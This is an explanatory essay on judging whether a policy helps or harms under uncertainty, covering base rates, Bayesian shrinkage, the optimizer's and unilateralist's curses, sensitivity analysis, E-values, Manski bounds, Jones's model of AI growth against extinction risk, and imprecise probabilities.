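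The evidence is old and comes from one country. The reviewers searched again in 2011 and found no new trial that met their criteria. A gentler modern programme might therefore do better, but its supporters would have to show that, and many have not tried. In 2003 the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring Chicago's schools to set up tours of state prisons for pupils at risk of committing crimes. The producer of the 1979 film later made a series, *Beyond Scared Straight*, which had the highest ratings in its network's history.

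### Can anyone predict the direction?

Base rates would matter less if experts could tell in advance which policies would backfire. At Microsoft, Kohavi and colleagues showed people eight pairs of web pages from past tests and asked which page in each pair had done better, or whether there was no significant difference. They offered a polo shirt for six correct answers. More than 200 people entered and nobody won. The average score was 2.3, while guessing would give about 2.7. The organisers wanted to make a point and may have picked surprising tests. But in a separate contest at a firm that had designed six versions of a property-search box, 3 of 21 people picked the winner, which is also close to chance.

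Experts do better at predicting the size of an effect. In 2023 Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported that rounding the corners of a website's buttons increased clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Power Analysis is Essential* (2026) on three websites with between 1.9 and 2.9 million users each. They found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. Before they had any of these results, they asked practitioners to forecast the effect. Among the 87 who had worked on more than ten tests, the median forecast was an increase of 0.1% and the highest was 8.2%. The practitioners were volunteers and nobody had checked their past accuracy, but they evidently knew that such changes rarely have much effect.

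AI models have done better than people in some comparisons. Luo and colleagues (2024) gave language models and neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, one real and one with its findings altered, and asked which was real. The models were right about 81% of the time and the neuroscientists about 63%. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. Newer models may well do better. However, predicting how people will answer a survey just after reading a message is much easier than predicting how an industry will behave five years after a new rule. Predictions that correlate highly with measured effects can also get the direction of some effects wrong, particularly when the effects are small.

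### Starting from the base rate

The practitioners who expected a gain of 0.1% were doing informally what Bayes' rule does with numbers. A decision-maker starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how similar policies have turned out, and combines it with the estimate for the new policy. If both are normal (bell-shaped), the best estimate of the true effect is a weighted average:

(m/τ² + x/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

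Here m is the average effect of similar policies, and τ is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of those effects. The new estimate is x, and s is its standard error, the typical size of its random error. Statisticians call this shrinkage because the result is closer to the prior mean, m, than x is.

The safety rule had an estimated value of +5. Each percentage point in the probability of success is worth one unit of harm, so if the 0.65 could easily be wrong by 20 points, the +5 has a standard error of about 20. Now imagine that similar rules have had an average effect of −1, with a standard deviation of 5. The combined estimate is:

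(−1/25 + 5/400) / (1/25 + 1/400) = −0.0275 / 0.0425 ≈ −0.65

The combined estimate is now negative. The record of similar rules carries 16 times as much weight as the new estimate, so the combined estimate is only a seventeenth of the way from −1 to +5. The regulator should reject the rule, although there is still about a 45% chance that its true effect is positive. For a positive combined estimate, the regulator would need either a new estimate above +16 or a standard error below about 11.

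This calculation depends heavily on the prior. With a prior mean of +1 instead of −1, the answer would be about +1.2, so with evidence this weak the regulator is relying largely on the record of past rules. The reviews of medicine and youth crime found averages slightly above zero, so a mean of −1 would need its own justification, for example that similar rules had usually achieved little and cost something to obey. People can also disagree about which rules are similar. And if the regulator arrived at 0.65 by thinking about how such rules usually fare, shrinking it again would count that evidence twice.

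The normal distribution may also understate how often very large effects occur. If one rule in a hundred is a spectacular success or a disaster, the regulator should shrink an extreme estimate less than the formula implies.

The reported 55% gain from rounded corners had a standard error of roughly 27 percentage points. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues say that such changes usually have effects below 1% and rarely above 2 or 3%. With a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 to 3 percentage points, the estimate shrinks from 55% to between 0.1% and 0.7%, close to what the large experiments found.

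A base rate changes the meaning of a significant result too. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give the probability that a significant improvement is a false alarm:

απ / [απ + (1 − β)(1 − π)]

In this formula, π is the share of ideas that have no real effect, α is the chance that a useless idea passes the test, and 1 − β is the chance that a useful one does. Here α is 0.025, because only improvements count as passing, and 1 − β is the usual 0.8. Kohavi (2022) applies the formula to several companies. At Microsoft, where about 33% of ideas succeed, about 6% of apparent successes are false alarms. At Booking.com and Netflix, where 10% succeed, 22% are. False alarms make up a much larger share of apparent successes in small experiments. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer discuss a published test with 157 visitors in which a new page appeared to more than quadruple sales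 or sign-ups. They calculate that such a test had about a 3% chance of detecting a realistic improvement, so even at Microsoft's success rate the result would be more likely false than true.

### Choosing the highest estimate

A regulator usually chooses among several proposed rules, adopting the one that analysts estimate to have the highest value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Each estimate is the true value plus some error, and the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one with a large error in its favour.

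The proof takes one line. Let Vᵢ be the estimate for option i and μᵢ its true value, with each Vᵢ correct on average. Then:

E[max Vᵢ] ≥ max E[Vᵢ] = max μᵢ

On average, the highest estimate is at least as high as the true value of the best option, and therefore at least as high as the average true value of the option the regulator chooses. If five rules have no effect and each estimate has a standard error of 20, the highest estimate will average about +23. With ten such rules, it will average about +31. The disappointment is greater when there are more candidates or the estimates are noisier.

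If the rules really differ, choosing the one with the highest estimate still helps. Suppose the regulator estimates the effects of five rules from the population described earlier, which has an average effect of −1 and a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate again averages about +23, while that rule's true effect averages about +0.4. This is far below the estimate, but better than the average of −1 from picking a rule at random.

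Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking every estimate before comparing them. If the prior is accurate, the winner's adjusted estimate is then correct on average. Shrinking can change which option wins, because noisier estimates shrink more. For example, a second rule's estimate of +3, with a standard error of 3, would shrink to about +1.9 and beat the safety rule's, which fell from +5 to −0.65.

A simpler remedy is to test the chosen policy again and estimate its effect from the new data alone, since the lucky errors that helped it win will probably not recur. Journals create the same problem when they mainly publish statistically significant results. The experiment on rounded corners had only 919 visits, so only a gain of around 50% or more would have been significant. Any significant gain it found was therefore bound to be a large overestimate.

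### When any one actor can go ahead

The highest estimate can also decide the outcome when nobody compares the estimates. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider groups in which each member can act alone and affect everyone. In one of their examples, a team of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV, and any of them could publish the details. Even if they all mean well, whoever acts will tend to be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

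Suppose that any of five agencies could impose the safety rule on the whole country, and that its true value is −1. Each agency makes its own estimate, with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1, and acts if the estimate is above zero. A single agency will make this mistake with probability 0.16. The probability that at least one of the five does so is:

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58

With ten agencies, the probability would be 0.82. A harmful rule therefore becomes more likely to pass as more agencies are able to impose it, even if each is just as careful as before.

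Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg discuss several remedies. The agencies could share their evidence and reach a joint view, or agree to follow a vote or a common authority. If they cannot communicate, each could demand a higher estimate before acting, because its decision makes a difference only if the other four have decided not to act, and their decisions are evidence against acting. If helpful and harmful rules are equally common and equally important, the best threshold for five agencies is about 1.14 instead of zero.

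When the rule is good, some remedies lose much more of its value than others. The table compares a rule whose true value is −1 with one whose true value is +1.

| How the agencies decide | Chance that a harmful rule passes | Chance that a helpful rule passes |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agency can act if its estimate is above 0 | 0.58 | over 0.99 |
| Any one agency can act if its estimate is above 1.14 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
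| Three of the five must agree | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| They average their estimates | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| All five must agree | under 0.001 | 0.42 |

Critics of deference object that it also blocks good actions. Requiring unanimity, for instance, stops 58% of helpful rules because it gives every agency a veto. The outcome then depends on the most pessimistic estimate, which is the curse in reverse. Averaging the estimates loses almost nothing in this example, but the agencies must be willing to share them honestly. Letting any agency act would look much better than it does here if a helpful rule did ten times as much good as a harmful one did damage.

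The table also assumes that the agencies make independent errors. If they all rely on the same mistaken study, averaging their estimates or taking a vote will not correct the mistake. A doctor in the mid-1980s who deferred to colleagues about suppressing extra heartbeats would have gone on prescribing drugs that killed people. Deference is therefore harder to justify when a dissenter has evidence the others have not seen, though the dissenter can usually share it before acting. If secrecy or a deadline prevents this, the dissenter has to judge whether the others disagree because they lack the evidence or because they found it unconvincing.

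## What can sensitivity analysis show about the sign?

Sensitivity analysis means varying the assumptions of a calculation to see whether its conclusion changes. A regulator who cannot tell whether a number is right can use it to find how wrong the number would have to be to change the decision.

### How far each number can move

The simplest method changes one input at a time until the expected value reaches zero. For the safety rule, it starts from the regulator's best guesses, which give +5.

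| Input | Best guess | Value at which the sign flips | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.65 | 0.60 | −8% |
| Gain if the rule works | 40 | 32.3 | −19% |
| Loss if the rule backfires | 60 | 74.3 | +24% |

The last figure, for example, comes from solving 0.65 × 40 = 0.35 × L.

With a break-even value, the regulator does not have to defend an exact figure. Two experts may never agree on whether the loss is 50 or 70, but if both think it is below 74, their disagreement does not affect the sign. How much an input should worry the regulator depends on both its percentage margin and how accurately it is known. A 24% margin is ample if engineers can measure the loss to within 5%, but too small if their estimates differ by a factor of two.

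Each margin also assumes that the other two inputs are correct. If the chance of success is really 0.62, the rule is worth +2. If the loss is really 66, it is worth +2.9. If both are true, it is worth −0.3. A two-way map shows such combinations. Here the gain stays at 40, and the entries are the expected value of the rule:

| Chance of success | Loss of 40 | Loss of 60 | Loss of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
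| 0.55 | +4 | −5 | −14 |
| 0.60 | +8 | 0 | −8 |
| 0.65 | +12 | +5 | −2 |
| 0.70 | +16 | +10 | +4 |
| 0.75 | +20 | +15 | +10 |

Policy models often have dozens of inputs, which is too many to map. Many analysts therefore change one input at a time, which misses nearly all of the combinations. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* gives a geometric proof. The best guess sits at the centre of a cube whose sides are the ranges of the inputs. Changing one input moves straight from the centre towards a face, so every tested point lies inside the ball that just touches the faces. With three inputs the ball fills 52% of the cube, but with ten it fills only 0.25%, leaving the 99.75% that Saltelli (2016) reports as unexplored. That unexplored space is in the corners, where several inputs are far from their best guesses at once. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*,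 Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues found that 42% of the highly cited papers they reviewed failed to explore the inputs properly.

### Changing everything at once

Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs at once, so it can include cases where several are near their extremes. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws a value from each one, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the chance of success ranges from 0.5 to 0.8, the gain from 30 to 50, and the loss from 40 to 80, with all values in each range equally likely and the inputs independent. The expected value of the rule then averages +5, with a standard deviation of about 10, and is positive in about 67% of draws.

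The average matches the original calculation because the inputs are independent and the formula only multiplies and adds them. In a model with curves or thresholds, the average result can differ from the result at the best guesses, sometimes in sign. Related inputs can also change the average. Here it would drop to +4 if the loss rose steadily from 40 to 80 as the chance of success fell from 0.8 to 0.5.

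Variance-based methods go on to ask which input causes the spread. The index for an input X is the share of the variance in the result Y that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of X:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

In this simulation the index is about 0.70 for the chance of success, 0.15 for the loss and 0.13 for the gain. The remaining 1% or so comes from interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. When interactions are strong, the indices add up to much less than one, and analysts also calculate a total index for each input that includes every interaction involving it.

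The chance of success appears to matter most because the regulator gave it a wide range. If the range had been 0.62 to 0.68, its index would have been 0.09. A large index also doesn't necessarily mean that the sign is in doubt. With a range of 0.75 to 1, the chance of success would still account for most of the variance, but the rule would have a positive expected value in every draw.

### When a policy will probably help but is not worth adopting

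The 67% is the share of draws in which the rule's expected value is positive, not the chance that the rule will help, which is still 65%. Neither figure is enough to decide whether to adopt the rule.

Suppose the regulator is sure of the 0.65 and the gain of 40, but less sure of the loss. There is a 90% chance that the loss is 50 and a 10% chance that it is 300, because the less careful operators might cause a major accident. In the first case the rule has an expected value of +8.5, and in the second, −79. The average is:

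0.9 × 8.5 − 0.1 × 79 = 7.65 − 7.9 = −0.25

A report that the rule "passes in 90% of simulations" would be true, but a risk-neutral regulator who relied on it would choose wrongly. Conversely, a precaution against disaster can have a positive expected value even if it will probably make things worse. For example, a measure with a 20% chance of averting 100 units of harm and an 80% chance of adding 10 has an expected value of +12. Analysts who report only how often a policy helps leave out how much it helps or harms. Some of them also search the simulations for the combinations of inputs in which a policy fails, a method called scenario discovery.

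### How wrong could the evidence be?

All of these methods require someone to supply ranges, often from data on past policies. Suppose the regulator's optimism rests on a study in which regulated industries had half as many accidents as unregulated ones. The regulated industries could have been safer to begin with, but the regulator can calculate how strong this confounding would have to be to explain the difference.

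The best-known use of this idea helped to establish that smoking causes lung cancer. Studies in the 1950s found that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers about 60 times. Sceptics, including the statistician Ronald Fisher, suggested that some trait, perhaps genetic, made people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in a 1959 review, *Smoking and lung cancer* (reprinted in the *International Journal of Epidemiology* in 2009).

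Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a share a of smokers and a smaller share b of non-smokers have the trait. People without the trait have a cancer risk of r, and the trait adds d. The ratio of the two groups' risks is then:

(r + ad) / (r + bd) ≤ a/b

The inequality holds because adding the same r to the top and bottom of a ratio above 1 brings it closer to 1. The trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to produce a ninefold difference in risk. If more than one non-smoker in nine had the trait, it could not explain the difference, because more than 100% of smokers would need to have it.

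Nobody could name such a trait, and the candidates people proposed were all far too weakly linked to smoking, according to *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (Díaz, Lee and colleagues, 2023). *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) describes how, besides the calculation, the 1959 review dealt with the objection that the non-smokers who joined the studies were unusually healthy. That difference should have faded as the studies went on, but the association with smoking got stronger.

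The same kind of calculation can also show that evidence is weak. Several studies of women's health records suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected against heart disease, but randomised trials later found that it increased the risk. Díaz and colleagues report that a hidden factor only weakly associated with taking the hormones (odds ratio 1.13) could have accounted for the apparent benefit. They add that the therapy's true effect is still somewhat controversial.

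Cornfield's inequality looks only at how unevenly the hidden factor is spread. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, also take account of how strongly it affects the outcome. Let s be the largest ratio between the treated and untreated groups in how common any level of the factor is, and t the largest ratio by which the factor changes the risk of the outcome. Together they can distort an observed risk ratio by at most:

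B = st / (s + t − 1)

If t is enormous, B is close to s, which is Cornfield's result. If s and t are equal, solving for the value at which B equals the observed ratio RR gives the E-value:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For RR = 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A ratio below 1 has to be inverted first, so the E-value is also 3.4 for the study in which regulated industries had half as many accidents. A hidden factor could account for the whole difference if it were 3.4 times as common in the regulated industries and made accidents 3.4 times less likely. A factor only 2.5 times as common would have to make accidents six times less likely. A stronger factor could mean that the rules had increased accidents, so the E-value is the threshold beyond which the sign could change.

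VanderWeele and Ding (2017) show in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* that robustness to hidden differences is not the same as statistical significance. A larger sample makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't remove hidden differences between groups. One review found that breastfed children were 0.80 times as likely to get leukaemia as others, with a p-value below 0.001. Yet the E-value is only 1.8, and a factor associated with both breastfeeding and leukaemia by a ratio of 1.4 could bring the confidence interval up to 1. In another study, infants fed only on formula were 3.9 times as likely as breastfed infants to die of respiratory infections, and the E-value is 7.26.

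VanderWeele and Ding think that factors associated with both treatment and outcome by a ratio of two or three are uncommon in medicine and social science. An E-value of 3.4 is therefore fairly reassuring, though the formula covers any number of hidden factors together, and several modest ones could add up. How to interpret an E-value also depends on what the researchers have already adjusted for. A study that ignored firm size could have the same E-value as one that adjusted for it, but would deserve less trust. Badly measured outcomes and unrepresentative samples can also reverse a sign, and the E-value does not account for them.

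Outside knowledge can make such an analysis more decisive. Díaz and colleagues re-examined a study of nifurtimox, a drug for the parasitic infection Chagas disease. After 30 years, the original researchers had lost track of more than 90% of the untreated patients, which would normally rule out a useful comparison. They had also lost track of 36 of the 55 treated patients. Even if all 36 are counted as failures, 16 of the 55 (29%) had no sign of the parasite in their blood tests. Díaz and colleagues calculated that the evidence for a benefit would hold up if fewer than 19% of the treated patients would have cleared the infection without the drug. Other studies put the share who clear it without treatment at 5% or less.

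### What the data show without assumptions

In 1990, the economist Charles Manski took a stricter approach, asking what the data show without any assumption about why some people received a treatment and others did not. *Bounding Disagreements About Treatment Effects* (Manski and Nagin, 1998) applied this approach to young offenders in Utah, and *Manski Bounds* (Tabarrok, 2008) works through the figures. The courts sent 11% of 13,197 offenders to residential facilities. Within two years, 77% of that group had reoffended, compared with 59% of the others.

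The effect of residential treatment is the difference between how many would reoffend if everybody received it and how many would if nobody did. Let q₁ be the share of the untreated group who would have reoffended after treatment, and q₀ the share of the treated group who would have reoffended without it. The effect on reoffending is:

(0.11 × 0.77 + 0.89q₁) − (0.11q₀ + 0.89 × 0.59)

No one can observe q₁ or q₀, and each could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting q₁ to 0 and q₀ to 1 gives the lowest possible effect, and reversing them gives the highest. Manski and Nagin's bounds are −0.56 and +0.44 (the rounded figures in the formula give −0.55 and +0.45), so treatment might have lowered the reoffending rate by as much as 56 percentage points or raised it by as much as 44.

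When the outcome is a simple yes or no, bounds of this kind always include zero, so they never settle the sign. Whatever the data, each person might have done the same under the other sentence, in which case the treatment had no effect on anyone. The bounds are always 1 wide, because the weights on the two unknown shares add up to 1. This is half the range possible without any data, which runs from −1 to +1.

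Determining the sign requires an assumption. The table gives the bounds for offenders with at least two earlier referrals to the juvenile courts. A positive number means more reoffending. The district assumption is that the court district influences which sentence an offender gets, but not how well the sentence works.

| Assumption | Effect of treatment on reoffending |
|---|---|
| None | −0.65 to +0.35 |
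| Judges choose the sentence that best prevents reoffending | −0.04 to +0.13 |
| Judges send the worst offenders to treatment | −0.65 to +0.02 |
| Judges choose the best sentence, plus the district assumption | +0.02 to +0.06 |
| Judges send the worst offenders, plus the district assumption | −0.62 to −0.11 |

Two analysts with the same data could thus reach opposite conclusions about whether treatment helps, depending on what they believe about judges. Manski and Pepper, in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, likewise found that some assumptions about American homicide figures from 1975 and 1977 implied that the death penalty increased homicide, while others implied that it deterred homicide.

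Some assumptions nearly presuppose the answer. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) discusses the assumption that treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse. This narrows the bounds, but it can't help a regulator find out whether a rule can backfire. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the bounds. A regulator could then see which assumption determines the sign and judge whether to believe it.

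### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones models when faster economic growth from AI would justify a risk of human extinction. His model shows how much a conclusion can change when nearly all the inputs are uncertain. In the simpler of two versions, using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a risk δ of extinction each year. Society chooses how many years to use it.

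The choice depends heavily on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit. Jones assumes that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption. With γ at 2, this implies that the average American already has six sevenths of the maximum utility, so even unlimited consumption could raise their utility by only a sixth.

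Using AI remains worthwhile until a year of life is worth 10%/δ times a year's consumption. If δ is 1%, this threshold is 10. With γ at 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + log c, where c is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, or when consumption is 55 times today's, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With γ at 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

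| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If δ is 2%, the target falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not use the AI at all, whatever the value of γ in the table. Jones describes both values of δ as made up. The break-even δ is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. As δ rises toward that value, the recommended use of AI falls steeply but not suddenly. With γ at 1 and δ at 1.5%, society should use AI for about seven years and accept a risk of about 10%.

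The second version replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start and compares AI with ordinary growth of 2% a year. It also allows for a singularity, in which consumption immediately becomes infinite, and for medical advances that cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, death rate halved |
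|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, infinite wealth barely changes the answer because utility from consumption has a ceiling. Longer lives change it a great deal, since a lower death rate directly offsets the risk of extinction.

The effect of the discount rate, which sets how much less the future counts than the present, depends strongly on the death rate. Suppose γ is 2 and AI brings a singularity. If the death rate stays the same, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more to lose. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people also gain from longer lives. An analyst who varied only the discount rate would therefore get the direction of its effect wrong in one of the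 two cases. The 91% is partly due to the assumption that the birth rate stays constant while people live longer, which makes the population grow faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births a year, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%.

These results narrow the disagreement among people who accept the model. Those who expect AI only to raise incomes can argue about γ and δ, while those who expect it to extend lives must also argue about medicine and the discount rate. The calculation does not show which values are right, and it does not test what Jones left out. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, and changing γ does not account for that view. Jones also notes that society might invest in safety, or delay using AI until the risk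 had fallen.

Later work addresses some of these omissions. The *American Economic Review: Insights* published the original paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*, and a follow-up, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025), examines the cost of making AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of pausing. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code, which found the best pause among nearby alternatives instead of the best overall. Running that code with different inputs would have repeated the error. The corrected code found cases in which some pause was optimal.

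## What if the evidence does not fix a single probability?

Sensitivity analysis can show that the sign of a policy's expected value depends on a probability, but not what that probability is. Suppose the evidence allows any chance of success, p, from 0.5 to 0.75 for the safety rule. The expected value is 100p − 60, so it ranges from −10 to +15 and is zero when p is 0.6. A regulator who maximises expected value has to choose a single value of p before deciding. Some philosophers and statisticians think the regulator should keep the whole range and decide in some other way.

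### The case for a set of probabilities

On this view, a regulator's beliefs form a set of probability distributions because the evidence does not single out one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has a precise opinion that fits the evidence and updates that opinion by Bayes' rule. The regulator believes whatever all the members agree on.

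A range can arise even from precise estimates. Suppose the safety rule works if the costs of complying stay low and neighbouring regions do not relax their own standards to attract business. If either condition fails, the activity moves to less careful operators. The evidence gives each condition a probability of 0.75 but says nothing about how they are related. If they always hold or fail together, the rule works with probability 0.75. If they never fail together, one or the other fails half the time, and the rule works with probability 0.5. In general:

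max(0, P(X) + P(Y) − 1) ≤ P(X and Y) ≤ min(P(X), P(Y))

Two ways a regulator might pick a number from this range both seem neutral, but they give the rule's expected value opposite signs. Treating the two conditions as independent gives a probability of 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, which makes the rule worth −3.75. Taking the midpoint gives 0.625, which makes it worth +2.5.

The philosopher James Joyce argues that a single probability also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses should give heads a probability of 0.5. Someone who knows nothing about a coin may also say 0.5, because they have no reason to favour either side. Sets of probabilities can represent the first belief as 0.5 and the second as the whole range from 0 to 1. Defenders of single probabilities reply that these can already represent the difference,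 because a few more heads would change the second person's probability much more than the first's. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the tested coin, a preference like the one many people show in Ellsberg's experiment.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, opposes sets of probabilities but gives an example in their favour. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that in some cases any definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary", and the statistician Peter Walley thought that beliefs based on little evidence should be indeterminate. Both were concerned with missing information rather than limited brainpower. *Rational Choice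 Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* (Weirich) also argues that more thought does not help when the information is missing.

Levi thought that sets of probabilities also handle disagreement better. Suppose one expert gives each of two conditions a probability of 1/3 and another gives each 2/3, but both consider the conditions independent. Averaging their opinions gives each condition a probability of 1/2 and both together a probability of 5/18, whereas independence would make it 1/4. The conditions are therefore not independent under the average, although both experts believe they are.

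### Five ways to decide

If the regulator keeps the whole range, it can choose in several ways. The table applies five of them to the safety rule, with the value of not adopting the rule set at zero.

| Decision rule | What it requires | Verdict on the safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Treat one option as better only if it has higher expected value under every distribution in the set | Unranked |
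| E-admissibility | Choose any option that has the highest expected value under at least one distribution | Adopt or reject |
| Maxmin expected utility | Choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest | Reject (−10 against 0) |
| Minimax regret | Choose the option whose largest regret is smallest | Adopt (10 against 15) |
| Hurwicz | Give weight α to an option's highest expected value and 1 − α to its lowest | Adopt if α is above 0.4 |

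Under both maximality and Levi's E-admissibility, the regulator may adopt the safety rule or not. The two criteria can differ when there are more than two options. Suppose a milder rule would avert 19 units of harm if it worked and add 31 if it backfired. It does better than no rule when p is above 0.62, and better than the original rule when p is below 0.58. Neither alternative beats it throughout the range, so maximality permits it. But for every value of p at least one alternative does better, so it isn't E-admissible. Levi's full theory can narrow the choice further by using the decision-maker's values.

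The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out maxmin expected utility in 1989. A regulator who follows it evaluates each option using the probability distribution least favourable to that option. For the safety rule, that distribution has p = 0.5 and gives an expected utility of −10, so the regulator rejects the rule.

Regret is the difference between what the best option would have achieved and what the chosen option achieves. If p is 0.5, a regulator who adopts the safety rule does 10 units worse, in expectation, than one who rejects it. If p is 0.75, a regulator who rejects the rule does 15 units worse, in expectation, than one who adopts it. Minimax regret therefore favours adoption, because its largest regret is smaller. This calculation compares expected values across the possible probabilities. Comparing final outcomes without using probabilities would favour rejection,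 because adopting a rule that backfires has a regret of 60, while rejecting one that would have worked has a regret of 40.

Under the Hurwicz rule, the safety rule scores 15α − 10(1 − α), or 25α − 10, which is positive when α is above 0.4. The weight α describes how optimistic the decision-maker is, and no fact about the industry determines it.

These decision rules use the same evidence, gain and loss, and they give different answers here only because the range contains the break-even probability. If the range ran from 0.62 to 0.75, all of them would require adoption, and if it ran from 0.5 to 0.58, all of them would require rejection. When the rules give different answers, the choice depends on how the regulator feels about not knowing the odds, so it would be misleading to call one of the answers "what the evidence supports".

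More evidence can remove the disagreement without producing a single probability. Suppose the regulator observes something that is twice as likely when the rule works as when it backfires. Bayes' rule doubles the odds of success for each probability in the set, so 0.5 becomes 0.67, 0.75 becomes 0.86, and the whole range is now above 0.6.

### Problems with maxmin and regret

One extreme distribution can determine the result under maxmin. Suppose nineteen advisers estimate the chance of success at between 0.65 and 0.75, and a twentieth says 0.55. The lowest expected value is −5, so the regulator rejects the rule, and would do so even if there were a thousand optimistic advisers. If the set included a probability of zero, the lowest expected value would be −60 however large the gain from success. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin suggested in 1982 that decision-makers should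 grade distributions by reliability and use only those that are reliable enough. This lets the regulator exclude an unreliable outlying estimate, but the result may then depend on where the regulator sets the cutoff.

If the regulator applies maxmin to changes instead of totals, it favours whatever is already in place, just as it would if it refused to act under doubt. Adoption has a worst case of −10 and repeal a worst case of −15, so the regulator would do neither. Comparing total harm avoids this. Expected harm is 100 without the rule and between 85 and 110 with it, so a maxmin regulator should prefer no rule, whether or not one already exists, because the worst case with the rule is 110.

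Minimax regret has a different weakness. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose somebody proposes deregulation, which would add 40 units of harm if the safety rule would have worked and avert 60 if it would have backfired.

| Option | Value if p = 0.5 | Value if p = 0.75 | Largest regret without deregulation | Largest regret with deregulation |
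|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rule | −10 | +15 | 10 | 20 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Deregulation | +10 | −15 | – | 30 |

Deregulation has the largest regret of the three, so the regulator rejects it. But with deregulation among the options, adopting the safety rule could forgo 20 units instead of 10, so the regulator switches to making no change. An interest group could exploit this by putting a hopeless proposal on the agenda. A defender of minimax regret can reply that regret is about missed opportunities, so it should depend on which opportunities exist. That seems reasonable for a person who will have to live with the regret, but it is less persuasive for a public body, whose choice between two policies should not depend on a third it has already rejected.

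When there are only two options, a regulator using minimax regret adopts the safety rule exactly when the midpoint of the range is above 0.6. This is also odd, because a regulator who declined to choose a probability ends up acting as if it were the midpoint, 0.625. The Hurwicz rule gives the same result when α is one half.

### The case for a single probability

Elga argues that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities, because there is no acceptable way to act on imprecise ones. His argument uses two bets on the same claim. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Someone offers you Bet A and then immediately offers you Bet B. You know about both from the start, care only about money, and learn nothing in between. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so turning both down makes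 no sense. But if your probability for the claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, maximality allows you to decline each bet.

A regulator could make the same mistake. Suppose a separate measure would avert 70 units of harm in the cases where the safety rule backfires and add 30 in the cases where it works. Its expected value runs from −5 to +20, so maximality allows the regulator to reject it, as it does the safety rule. A regulator who decided on each separately could therefore reject both, even though adopting both would avert 10 units whatever happened. Considering them together would prevent this, because the package beats doing nothing under every distribution.

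Stricter decision rules avoid the mistake, but Elga thinks they defeat the purpose of having a range. Someone who always bets according to the midpoint of 0.1 to 0.8 should be willing to pay up to $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. If the evidence is too weak to support a probability of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see how it could support a price of exactly $45.

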